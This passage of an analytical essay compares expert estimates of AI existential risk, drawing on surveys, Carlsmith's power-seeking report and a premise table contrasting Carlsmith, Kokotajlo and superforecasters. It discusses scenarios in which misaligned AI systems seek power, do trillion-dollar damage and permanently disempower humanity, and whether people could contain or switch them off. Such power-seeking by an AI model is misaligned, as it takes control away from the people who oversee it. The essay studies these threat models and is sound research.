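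Timing separated the groups more clearly. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Their estimates of the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

The concerned group also wasn't very pessimistic by the standards of this debate. Its highest final estimate was 55%, far below what MIRI's leaders expect if governments don't act. The project is therefore better evidence of how moderates differ from sceptics than of how Yudkowsky differs from Christiano.

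*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control.

Only 15% of Field's participants who were familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, which would make it a failure of recognition. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, and when Field gave participants a short passage on AI risk, their opinions barely changed.

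None of his nine statements concerned coordination or political will, so the survey could not have shown that either was the main source of disagreement. Only about 9% of the respondents, around ten people, were safety researchers, which is too few to compare the pessimists among them with the moderates.

*Why They Disagree*, a more recent working paper from the business school INSEAD, studies arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims. This could separate a dispute about values from one about evidence. But the categories don't correspond to competence, coordination and political will, because a causal claim might concern the behavior of an AI, a company or a government.

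### A substitution test with real estimates

The closest thing to a substitution test comes from a report Carlsmith wrote in 2021. He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, asked other people to review the report. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects estimates from a dozen named and anonymous reviewers, whose totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

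A group of superforecasters later answered the same questions. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares their estimates from May 2023 with his own. The table also includes Kokotajlo's estimates. Each estimate is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build powerful AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 77% | 80% |
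| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 1% |

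Carlsmith and Kokotajlo disagreed most about whether people would contain AI systems that had already gone wrong, and next about how hard it was to build safe ones. Replacing Carlsmith's figures with Kokotajlo's one at a time multiplies the overall probability by 2.4 for disempowerment, 1.9 for the difficulty of alignment, 1.4 for the premise about $1 trillion of damage, and at most 1.2 for any other premise.

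Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about disempowerment. They thought alignment was harder than he did, but his probability of permanent disempowerment, given the earlier premises, was eight times theirs.

That premise is not a measure of civilizational adequacy, since containment can fail because governments respond badly or because the AI is too powerful for any government to stop. In his review, Kokotajlo was pessimistic about society's response and thought there were many ways not to get a useful warning shot. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose overall estimate was 0.5%, thought correction would be relatively easy with good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. Neither gave a separate figure for society's share of the problem.

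Soares, a pessimist, came closest to treating society as the main reason for his disagreement with a moderate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the report's 5% risk estimate much too low. According to the summary of his review, he expected such an incompetent response that humanity would probably fail even if alignment were not especially hard. He also doubted that people would respond adequately to warning shots. But "incompetent" could describe leaders who don't understand the danger, can't cooperate or won't accept the losses.

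Some people's estimates for the premises also multiply to less than their overall estimates. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his total, and the superforecasters' multiply to 0.2%, compared with their total of 1%. Both Kokotajlo and Soares worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. If people's totals include routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, swapping their estimates for the premises will explain only part of the disagreement.

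The camps may also form their estimates differently. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), an online discussion, Shah said he spreads probability over many possible futures and didn't see why anyone should reason from a single "mainline" expectation. A participant who sympathized with Yudkowsky wanted optimists to describe at least one hopeful future in full detail, to check that its good features could all occur together.

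A moderate might expect governments to recognize the danger in futures where AI advances slowly, and to accept large sacrifices in futures where it causes a disaster. Each expectation could be reasonable even if there are very few futures in which governments do both in time. To find out which part of adequacy the moderate and a pessimist disagree about, researchers would have to ask them about the same future, with the same number of years to act.
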